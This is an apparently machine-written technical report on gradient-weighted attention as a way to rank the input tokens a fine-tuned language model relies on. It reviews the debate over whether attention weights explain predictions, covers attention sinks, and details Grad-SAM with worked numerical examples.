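# Using attention gradients to separate important input tokens from merely correlated ones in fine-tuned language models

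## Background: tokens, attention, gradients and fine-tuning

Gradient-weighted attention estimates how much a language model's prediction depends on each word of a text. It works on transformers, the type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation and that has since become the standard design for large language models. This report considers fine-tuned models, which are trained first on a large amount of general text and then on labelled examples of one outcome, such as whether a film review is positive or whether readers click on a headline. Researchers can run experiments to test whether each of a dozen words affects such an outcome, but testing the tens of thousands of words in a model's vocabulary is impractical, so they need a shortlist.

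A person reading the film review "This is not a good Spielberg film" can tell that it is negative from "not" and "good" together. The director's name and the full stop don't indicate whether the review is positive or negative, but a model fine-tuned to classify reviews may still rely on them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, show a classifier that labelled a lukewarm review positive. The reviewer had called Spielberg a great storyteller but admitted that this film had failed to please. Wang and colleagues attribute the mistake to Spielberg's name, which had mostly appeared in favourable reviews during training.

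### Tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, either a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that most English tokens match words, often with the preceding space attached. Text in other languages takes more tokens per word. In their example, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

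Byte-pair encoding is a common way to build the vocabulary of tokens. It starts from single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size its designer wants. According to the University of Washington's slides *Tokenization* (2026), the procedure first splits the text before spaces and punctuation marks, so a full stop becomes a token of its own. Frequent words become single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Data visualization empowers", in which "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers".

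A tokenizer may also split a surname such as "Spielberg", depending on its vocabulary. Scoring whole words then requires recombining the pieces. Wang and colleagues joined the pieces and added up their attention scores.

### Attention heads and layers

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Apart from the position information, the vector for "good" starts out the same in "good" and "not good". Attention heads are the parts of the network that then add information from other tokens.

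A head works in steps, which Jurafsky and Martin lay out in their chapter on transformers. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of learned numbers and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length, $d_k$, gives a score:

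$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues put in the division because long vectors tend to produce large scores, and they suspected that with large scores the next step would hardly respond to small changes. That step is the softmax function. It turns the scores, which can be any numbers at all, into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

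The head's output at position $i$ is the average of the value vectors, each counted according to its weight: $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one head gives a score of 2 to "not", 1 to "good", 0 to "Spielberg" and −1 to the full stop, ignoring the other tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives attention weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Now suppose each value vector is a single number: −2 for "not", 1.5 for "good", 1 for "Spielberg" and 0 for the full stop. The weighted average is roughly −0.8, mostly because of "not". The full stop would contribute nothing at any weight because its value is zero, which is part of why researchers dispute whether attention weights alone can explain a prediction.

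A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that different heads can pick up different relations between tokens. The original transformer had 6 layers on its input side, with 8 heads per layer. Current language models have from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a Google model that became a standard base for text classifiers, has 12 layers of 12 heads in its smaller version, or 144 heads in total. Each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of positions, so a text of 512 tokens, the longest BERT accepts, produces about 38 million attention weights.

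In each layer, the attention heads are followed by a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The heads and the network both add their results to the vector already at that position. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "good" represents more than that word, and may also include the effect of "not".

### Where the prediction comes from

The last layer produces a vector at every position, but a classifier needs only one. BERT-type models base the prediction on the final vector of a special classification token, which the software puts in front of every text. This works because attention in BERT runs in both directions, so the first position can use information from all the tokens after it.

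In GPT-type models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. A classification token at the front could therefore attend only to itself. Only the last position can draw on the entire text, so the prediction comes from there.

Compressing a text into one vector loses useful information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that, in BERT-type models, the other tokens and the intermediate layers hold useful information that the classification token's final vector lacks.

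The model multiplies the chosen vector by one more matrix to get a single number for each label, called the logit. Logits have no fixed range, and another softmax converts them into probabilities. When there are two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits. A difference of 0 gives "positive" a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8 per cent. Near 100 per cent, the probability barely changes even when the logits change a lot, which is a reason to measure a token's effect on the logit instead.

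In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to classify film reviews. Their prompt contained the review and two options, "A" for negative and "B" for positive. At the last position, the model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. They used only the logits for "A" and "B", taking the difference between them as a measure of which option the model favoured.

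### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining gives a model its general command of language. GPT-type models learn to predict the next token. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues chose 15 per cent of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the model to recover the originals. Neither task involves judging films.

Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples. Eshuijs and colleagues used 24,862 film reviews from IMDB, half positive and half negative. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the correct labels, then shifts the parameters, the learned numbers in the matrices, slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Devlin and colleagues adjusted all 110 million parameters of the smaller BERT this way. They added only the matrix that produces the logits, which has 1,536 entries for two labels. For one widely used set of language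 tasks, they went through the training data just three times.

Practitioners differ in how much of the pretrained model they update during fine-tuning. Jurafsky and Martin report that classifiers usually reach reasonable accuracy with minimal changes to the pretrained parameters, often only in the last few layers. However much is updated, fine-tuning starts from the attention patterns learned in pretraining, and some of what the attention heads do may have little to do with the outcome.

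The labels are the only guide in this procedure. If the reviews that mention Spielberg happen to be mostly favourable, relying on his name reduces the training error just as relying on "good" does, and the labels don't distinguish the two cases. A token that the model relies on for this reason, though it has no bearing on the task, is a shortcut. The correlation also affects the model's internal vectors. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that a fine-tuned model places "Spielberg" close to words that do express praise.

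### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when some other quantity changes by a very small amount. If raising the quantity by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.02, the gradient is −2. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on tracing predictions back to inputs, gives the intuition that a token is important if changing it would change the output a lot.

During training, the gradients of the error with respect to the model's parameters are used to adjust those parameters. An attention gradient is the gradient of a logit with respect to an attention weight. Parameters are often called "weights" too, but attention weights are not parameters. The model calculates them afresh for each text from its parameters and the tokens. Computing attention gradients leaves the parameters unchanged. It uses the same algorithm as training, backpropagation, which works backwards from the output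 through the layers and yields the gradients for all the attention weights in a text in a single pass.

Suppose the output of the invented head above is the logit for "positive". The gradient of the logit with respect to the attention weight on "not" is then −2, the value attached to that token. Raising this weight from 0.64 to 0.65, with the other three held fixed, lowers the logit by 0.02. (A real softmax would lower the other weights to compensate, but the gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone.) The gradient for "good" is 1.5, so more attention to that token would push the prediction towards "positive". In a full model, many layers lie between a head and the logit, and the gradient includes their effect. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each gradient by the corresponding attention weight.

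A gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the current state, and removing a token is a large change. Ablation measures the effect of removal directly by deleting or masking the token, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. The notes from Bau Lab treat ablation as the closest thing to ground truth about importance. However, it is slow because each token needs a separate run, and the gaps it leaves can make sentences unnatural, so the model may respond to them in unusual ways.

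### Three questions about a token

Gradients and ablation both provide evidence about whether a model uses a particular token. The answer is specific to that model, because a second model fine-tuned on the same reviews from a different starting point might depend on other words.

No model is needed to check whether a token correlates with an outcome in the data. For example, one can count how often "Spielberg" appears in positive and negative reviews. The result holds for that collection of reviews whether or not any classifier relies on the name.

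Wang and colleagues call a token "genuine" if it causally affects the label and "spurious" if it merely correlates with it. In a film review, where the label is the verdict, the test is whether changing the word would change the verdict. Replacing "good" with "dreadful" would change it, but replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name would not, although the model's prediction may flip. Wang and colleagues expect both kinds of token to influence a model's predictions, so a method that finds the tokens a model depends on will return "good" and "Spielberg" together. When the label records something readers do, such as clicking on a headline, it takes an experiment to determine whether a token is genuine, because rereading the text can't settle it.

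A model may ignore a token that correlates with the verdict, or depend on one that doesn't. For example, "not" occurs in praise ("not a dull moment") as well as in complaints, so it may correlate only slightly with the verdict, but a competent model has to depend on it to get "not good" right. The full stop appears in nearly every review, favourable or not, so it can hardly correlate with the verdict at all, and only a test of the model can show whether a given prediction depends on it.

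## What attention weights alone say about importance

Attention weights look like a ready-made ranking of tokens. Researchers have often used them that way, shading the words of a text by weight and treating the darkest ones as the reasons for the prediction. The practice rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The vector at a position represents the token at that position.
2. The positions with the most weight contribute most to a head's output.
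3. The prediction depends on how the head divides its attention, so different weights would have led to a different prediction.

If all three conditions hold, a token with a high attention weight must matter to the prediction. Experiments since 2019 have found models in which each condition fails.

### Attention compared with other measures

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first tested whether attention ranks the words of a text in much the same order as other measures of importance, as it should if attention measures importance. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, a common design for text models before transformers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a running state at each step. Their network, a BiLSTM, read each text both forwards and backwards and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer on top gave each word one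 weight, and the classifier used the weighted average of these vectors.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention weights on datasets that included film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital records. For each text, it compared the weights with the change in output after deleting each word, and with the gradient of the output with respect to each input word (a different quantity from the attention gradient). It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. Across all the datasets, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

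Kendall's τ counts every word, so a long tail of irrelevant words can lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute other parts of the study but find this part convincing.

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the comparison on hospital notes. Its models predicted readmission, death within a year, 25 types of illness, and complications after hip or knee surgery. The average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49, yet the attention layer helped the models. For death within a year, it raised the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) from 0.74 to 0.83. Attention can therefore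 improve a model's predictions without reliably ranking the words behind them.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested whether predictions depend on the attention weights by changing the weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in output. This change was often tiny, even where one word had originally received a large share of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01.

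One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave it a 1 per cent probability of being positive, with a high weight on "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead and produced the same probability. They conclude that a picture of the original weights would mislead anyone who took "waste" to be the cause of the prediction. Moving the weights did change the output in some cases, such as when the model recognised diabetes in a patient's record, probably because a few words settle the diagnosis.

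In the study of clinical notes, Jain and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the words in the notes and turned the size of each word's coefficient into an attention weight. These weights reflect how strongly a word is associated with the outcome across patients. Putting them into the trained network changed the AUC from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission, from 0.79 to 0.81 for knee-surgery complications, and from 0.86 to 0.81 for types of illness. They often differed considerably from the network's own attention weights. Rankings based on correlation and on attention can thus support predictions of similar quality while favouring different words.

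Wiegreffe and Pinter object that no model had to produce the alternative attention weights in Jain and Wallace's 2019 experiments. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so a search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output, and was likely to succeed.

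Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. The models succeeded, but their attention differed less from the original's than it had in the searches on single texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original models with equal weights for all words. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy on a 100-point scale, by less than one point. Shuffling the weights will have little effect on a model that hardly needs them, so results on those datasets reveal little about models that do. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered F1 by about seven points.

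The most favourable result for attention in "Attention is not not Explanation" came from a simpler network that scored each word without seeing its neighbours, then combined the scores using a set of weights. On IMDB, its F1 was 0.905 with the BiLSTM's attention weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to imitate the BiLSTM's predictions while using different attention. The BiLSTM's attention had evidently picked out words that were informative about a review's sentiment. But a word can be informative to the second network even if the BiLSTM's prediction doesn't depend on it, so the result is better evidence about the data than about which words the BiLSTM used.

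The disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can offer one of several plausible explanations, and that the others don't make it false. They also accept that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of how a model links words to its prediction. Screening for important words requires a faithful explanation, because a word that looks like a plausible reason for the prediction may have had no effect on the model.

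### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. Some models had a final attention layer over sentences, and others had one over words.

Removing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. Redundancy may explain some of this. If several sentences of a question are about sport, the model can still choose the right topic after losing any one of them.

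Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient, which is the idea behind gradient-weighted attention. The attention order often beat the random order but did much worse than the two that used gradients. In 10 of the 16 models whose vectors included context, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. The product order often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order.

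To check whether the gradient order did better only by rearranging weights too small to be taken as signs of importance, Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, measured how much of the total attention each order removed before the decision flipped. The differences remained substantial. The gradient orders could skip items with a considerable share of the attention and still flip the decision sooner.

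The gap exists partly because attention weights have no sign. In "not good", both words may receive high weights although they push the prediction in opposite directions. A gradient has a sign, so it can separate the words that support a decision from those that oppose it. Removing the supporting words is the quickest way to overturn the decision.

Even with the better removal orders, the decision often flipped only after a large fraction of the words had been removed. This happened mostly in recurrent networks with attention over words, where the texts were usually hundreds of words long. In these cases, neither a short list of high-attention words nor one chosen by gradient adequately explained the decision.

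### From recurrent networks to transformers

The recurrent network was part of the cause. Before the attention layer receives the vector at the position of "good", the network has mixed in information from the surrounding words, so the weight at that position no longer reflects "good" alone. Both 2019 groups tested this with simpler models. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processed each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. When Serrano and Smith removed the context, decisions flipped much sooner, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better.

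Transformers also mix information between positions at each layer, so the premise that a vector represents the token at its position is doubtful for them too. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes how this mixing makes it hard to trace a prediction from attention in the deeper layers back to particular input tokens.

The numbers from 2019 may not apply to transformers, though. The BiLSTMs had one attention layer, which fed directly into the classifier. In a transformer, changing the weights in an early head also changes the vectors that later heads use to compute their own weights, and information already in a vector can bypass the head. A transformer might therefore tolerate changes to one head better than a BiLSTM tolerates changes to its only attention layer, but react more strongly to changes in all heads at once.

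In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) took BERT models fine-tuned on seven language tasks and forced one attention head at a time to give every token the same weight. This lowered performance for some heads, but in every task it raised performance for others, by up to 1.2 percentage points. High weights in the second group of heads are poor evidence that a token helps the model, but an average over all 144 heads counts them equally with the rest.

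### Separators, full stops and first tokens

Attention weight most visibly fails to measure contribution for tokens with little or no content. BERT's software puts a separator token at the end of each text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran pretrained BERT on passages of up to 128 tokens, two of them separators. Evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half. In the deepest layers, many heads favoured full stops and commas.

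The pattern persists after fine-tuning. In the final layer of Kovaleva and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the classification token, which the model uses to make its prediction, gave most weight to the separator in some tasks and to punctuation in the others. Fine-tuning on one task increased attention to negation words such as "not", but their weights remained negligible compared with those of the special tokens.

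One possible explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to distribute its attention even when no token is relevant. Clark and colleagues describe a head that links the objects of verbs to their verbs but, for words that aren't nouns, attends mostly to the separator. They suggest that separators receive this attention because they occur in every text, and that full stops and commas may receive it because they are nearly as common.

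In GPT-type models, the first token, the only one that every position can attend to, often takes this role. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that a modified softmax whose weights can sum to less than 1 cut the first token's share of attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which the model should act only after a trigger. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token wherever there is no trigger.

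A sink adds little to a head's output because its value vector is close to zero. In the invented example from the background section, the full stop had a value of 0 and a weight of 0.03, and the head's output was about −0.8. If the full stop's weight rises to 0.90 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.10 in the same proportions, the output shrinks to about −0.09. The full stop then has by far the highest weight but still adds nothing to the output.

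The gradient with respect to the full stop's attention weight is still zero because the full stop's value is zero. Clark and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. From layer 5 on, attention to the separator token becomes high, but the gradients for that attention become very small.

Deleting a sink can still do harm, because its share of the attention then goes to other tokens. In the example, the output would fall from −0.09 to −0.87. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) shrank the value vector of the first token in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. Sinks can therefore matter to a model as switches, even though their content is irrelevant to the outcome.

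Cunningham and Cirone propose a measure that takes the value vectors into account. If $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ after the head's output matrix, and $o_i$ is the combined output of the heads at position $i$, the contribution is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The fraction compares the lengths of the two vectors, and the cosine is negative if the token's contribution points against the overall output. The measure was tested on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by erasing the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest, excluding attention sinks. Attention weights alone predicted the effects worst. Including length improved the predictions, and including direction improved them most. These models were predicting the next token, so the size of the advantage may differ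 in fine-tuned classifiers.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Few recent authors defend raw attention weights as a measure of importance, but the theoretical dispute remains open. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes earlier attempts to settle it as inconclusive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents both positions. One is that different sets of attention weights can produce the same output, and the other is that the observed weights may still be one plausible hypothesis about the model's behaviour.

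A recent experiment separates the importance of a token from the attention it receives. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that inserting commas at clause boundaries helped language models retain information from earlier in a text. They then left the text unchanged and instead raised the attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no improvement, a larger Llama model seemed to get worse, and the results for a fourth model, OPT, roughly cancelled out. The Llama results come from only two runs per model. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances, but looked for benefits over longer ones.

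*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites the weakness of attention weights as a reason to use ablation in practical work. Methods that need less computation keep the weights but add information about their effect, either from gradients or by learning how much each head should count. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, reports that methods combining gradients with attention generally perform better than attention alone.

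## Gradient-weighted attention: definition, derivation and calculation

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The product estimates how much the output would change if the head stopped attending to the token.

### The product as an estimate of removal

Let $y$ be the model's output, for instance the logit for "positive", and let $a_j$ be the attention weight that one head gives to token $j$. Setting this weight to zero changes it by $-a_j$. If the output responds to the weight in a straight line, the change in output is the size of the step times the slope:

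$$\Delta y \approx -a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The token's score is the same product without the minus sign. A positive score means that removing this weight would lower the output, so attention to the token supports the outcome. The score is close to zero if the head hardly attends to the token or if the output hardly responds to that attention.

Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, write it for all the weights of a head at once. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, then

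$$y \approx \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Strictly speaking, the sum estimates the difference between the actual output and the output with all of the head's weights at zero.

The estimate would be exact if the head's output fed directly into the logit, because that output is a weighted sum and changes linearly with each weight. In a transformer, later layers with their own softmaxes and feedforward networks lie in between, so the slope at the current weight may not hold all the way down to zero. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports this problem in translation models. Attention gradients were a good indicator of which heads would affect accuracy if their attention changed, but the response was nonlinear and sometimes changed direction. The researchers therefore used gradients only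 to pick the most promising heads, then modified those heads and measured the accuracy.

The gradient also takes the value vectors into account. If $o$ is the head's output at one position, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial o}$$

This is why attention sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero, also have gradients close to zero. The product includes both the length and the direction of the value vector, which partly answers an objection from Qiang, Pan and colleagues in *AttCAT* (2022). They argue that explanations based on attention, including those that use attention gradients, disregard the size of the vectors that a head combines. Their objection does hold for raw attention weights.

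Their objection about skip connections is harder to answer. Skip connections carry part of a token's information around the attention heads. No attention weight controls this flow, so the product of attention and gradient doesn't measure it. Qiang and colleagues cite an estimate that skip connections in BERT carry about three times as much information as attention does.

### One head worked by hand

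Suppose a hypothetical head feeds directly into the logit for "positive". The gradient for each token is the amount that token would contribute if it received all the attention. The head's output is the sum of each token's attention weight times its gradient, which is 0.20.

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | Output with the weight at zero | Output with the token removed and the other weights rescaled |
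|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.10 | −4 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| good | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Spielberg | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| full stop | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The full stop receives the most attention but has a score of zero, while "not" receives the least and has the second-largest product in absolute terms. Many versions of the method set negative products to zero, which here would leave only "good" and "Spielberg" with nonzero scores and remove "not" from the explanation, even though it cancels most of the praise.

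The fifth column confirms that the product is exact here. Setting the weight on "good" to zero lowers the output from 0.20 to −0.30, a fall of 0.50. But a head can't drop one weight and leave the others alone, because softmax weights must sum to 1. If token $j$ disappears from the text and its share goes to the others in proportion, the new output is $(y - a_j v_j)/(1 - a_j)$, where $v_j$ now stands for the single number in the gradient column. Subtracting the old output gives

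$$\Delta y = -\frac{a_j\,(v_j - y)}{1 - a_j}$$

The effect of removing a token therefore depends on how far its contribution lies above or below the head's current output. The full stop contributes 0, which is below the current output of 0.20, so it dilutes the other tokens. Removing it raises the output by 0.16, to 0.36, even though its product is zero. Removing "Spielberg" changes the output by only 0.08, yet the products rank "Spielberg" above the full stop.

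*Explaining Transformers*, an online textbook chapter, says gradient-weighted attention eliminates attention sinks. The method removes them from a list of tokens whose content supports the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model would behave the same without them.

Taking the gradient one step earlier, with respect to the score $s_j$ that enters the softmax, would include the competition between tokens:

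$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - y)$$

This is the numerator of the removal formula. In the example, it is −0.42 for "not", 0.45 for "good", 0.06 for "Spielberg" and −0.09 for the full stop. The four numbers sum to zero because one token can gain attention only if others lose it.

The softmax causes a related problem for methods that trace scores back to the input vectors. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) examines a measure that multiplies each input vector by its gradient. It finds that the scores of a head's inputs need not add up to the score of its output, so the explanation may give some heads too much weight and others too little.

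Huang and Chan (2026) turn the distinction into two tests in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. In the fixed-routing test, they erase tokens but keep the attention weights from the original text, so the output changes mainly because the tokens' content is missing. In the dynamic-routing test, the model recalculates its attention after the erasure, as it does when someone deletes a word from a text and runs the model again. For a single head, the product predicts the result of the fixed-routing test.

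### From one head to a whole model

A full calculation for one text has seven steps:

1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and keep the attention weights from every head in every layer.
2. Choose a single number as the output to explain.
3. Backpropagate from that number to the attention weights.
4. Multiply each weight by its gradient.
5. Keep the negative products, set them to zero or take their absolute value.
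6. Add up the products over heads, layers and the positions that give the attention, so that each token gets one score.
7. Discard special tokens such as separators, and join word pieces into words.

The choice of output in step 2 depends on what the model predicts. A model that predicts a quantity, such as a click rate, has only one output. For a classifier, most implementations use the logit of one label. However, if the model has a single logit for "positive", a rule that keeps only positive products would pick out the words of praise in a negative review. Finding the words behind a negative prediction requires reversing the sign of the logit first. With two logits, the difference between them is a natural choice because it alone determines the probabilities.

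*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) gives an example of what such a difference can reveal in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each one as a token. One image was labelled "kite", meaning the bird of prey, but the model recognised a bald eagle. When Cui and colleagues contrasted the two logits, they found that the model treated the white head, the eagle's most distinctive feature, as evidence for "kite". The training data contained many bald eagles labelled "kite". According to Cui and colleagues, methods that explained one class at a time had missed this.

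Some implementations start from the training loss instead. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) uses cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer. For a classifier with two labels, the resulting gradients are those of the logit difference multiplied by $-(1-p)$. Once the sign is reversed, the ranking within a text stays the same. But the factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.0025 when the logits differ by 6. In an average over many texts, a confidently classified review would therefore count about 200 times less than a borderline one with the same gradients of the logit difference. An importance screen that averages scores over a collection should therefore start from logits.

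Step 6 is easy to get wrong in code. In the usual layout, each row of the attention matrix contains the weights one position gives to all the others, and each column contains the weights one token receives, so a token's score is the sum of its column. The code in *Explaining Transformers* carries out the first four steps for GPT-2, keeps the sign, and averages over heads and layers. It returns a square matrix, so users must decide which rows to include in each column's sum.

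The method of joining word pieces in step 7 also affects the ranking. If "Spielberg" consists of two pieces with scores of 0.06 and 0.04, adding them gives 0.10 and averaging gives 0.05. Adding treats the word as a unit that the model might lose whole, but it can favour rare words, which tend to have more pieces. If the scores keep their signs, positive and negative scores within a word can cancel each other out.

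### Grad-SAM: adding up the positive products

The best-known version for text classifiers is Grad-SAM, short for gradient self-attention maps. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, developed it for fine-tuned BERT models. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $N$ positions, the score of token $j$ is

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{lh}_{ij}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{lh}_{ij}}\right)$$

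Barkan and colleagues write the two position indices in the opposite order. A token scores highly if other positions attend to it and if more attention to it would raise the output. The method excludes the classification token, separators and padding from the ranking.

Barkan and colleagues set negative gradients to zero because they saw that most attention weights in BERT were close to zero and many of these had negative gradients. When the products of weight and gradient were summed over 144 heads, the many small negative products could outweigh the few large positive ones.

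The method was tested on BERT, fine-tuned separately for four tasks: classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST), the topic of news articles (AG News) and the sentiment of whole IMDB reviews, and answering true-or-false questions about a passage (MultiRC). In each text, the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores (30 per cent for IMDB) were kept and the rest were masked. The table gives the F1 score after masking, on a 100-point scale.

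| Score used to choose the tokens | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full text) | 90.4 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 68.2 |
| Attention weight alone | 80.1 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 63.2 |
| Signed gradient alone | 70.6 | 79.2 | 71.5 | 63.4 |
| Positive gradient alone | 81.9 | 91.1 | 94.6 | 65.7 |
| Attention × signed gradient | 81.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 63.6 |
| Attention × positive gradient (Grad-SAM) | 82.3 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 66.2 |

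Most of the improvement comes from dropping the negative gradients. On IMDB, this raises the F1 of the product from 74.3 to 94.9. Multiplying by the attention weight adds only 0.3 to 1.0 points over the positive gradient alone.

Barkan and colleagues also masked the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and measured the loss of accuracy. Grad-SAM caused a drop of 19.5 points on SST, 14.0 on AG News, 6.5 on IMDB and 12.2 on MultiRC. The signed product caused smaller drops of 15.2, 12.0, 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively. On AG News, ranking tokens by attention from the classification token, a method Barkan and colleagues took from earlier work, did better than Grad-SAM and lowered accuracy by 17.7 points.

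In tasks with more than two labels, such as AG News, Barkan and colleagues explained the logit of the correct label, whether or not the model had chosen it. When the model was wrong, the method therefore picked out tokens that supported the correct label. Keeping only those tokens could correct the mistake and raise F1 without showing what had caused the original prediction.

For the sentence "A great idea becomes a not great movie", Grad-SAM selected "not" and "great", and the model predicted negative sentiment from these two words alone. Attention from the classification token selected "becomes" and "great", from which the model predicted positive sentiment. The paper gives ten such examples, which it describes as randomly picked. In all ten, the prediction stays the same when the model is given only Grad-SAM's tokens and flips when it is given only the other method's. These examples show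 Grad-SAM at its best and can hardly be typical, because the two methods differ by only 1.1 points of F1 on SST and 1.0 on AG News.

### Carrying scores through the layers

Summing the products over all layers treats each position as if it still represented its original token, which is doubtful in the later layers. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf developed a method intended to trace the information at each position back to the tokens it came from.

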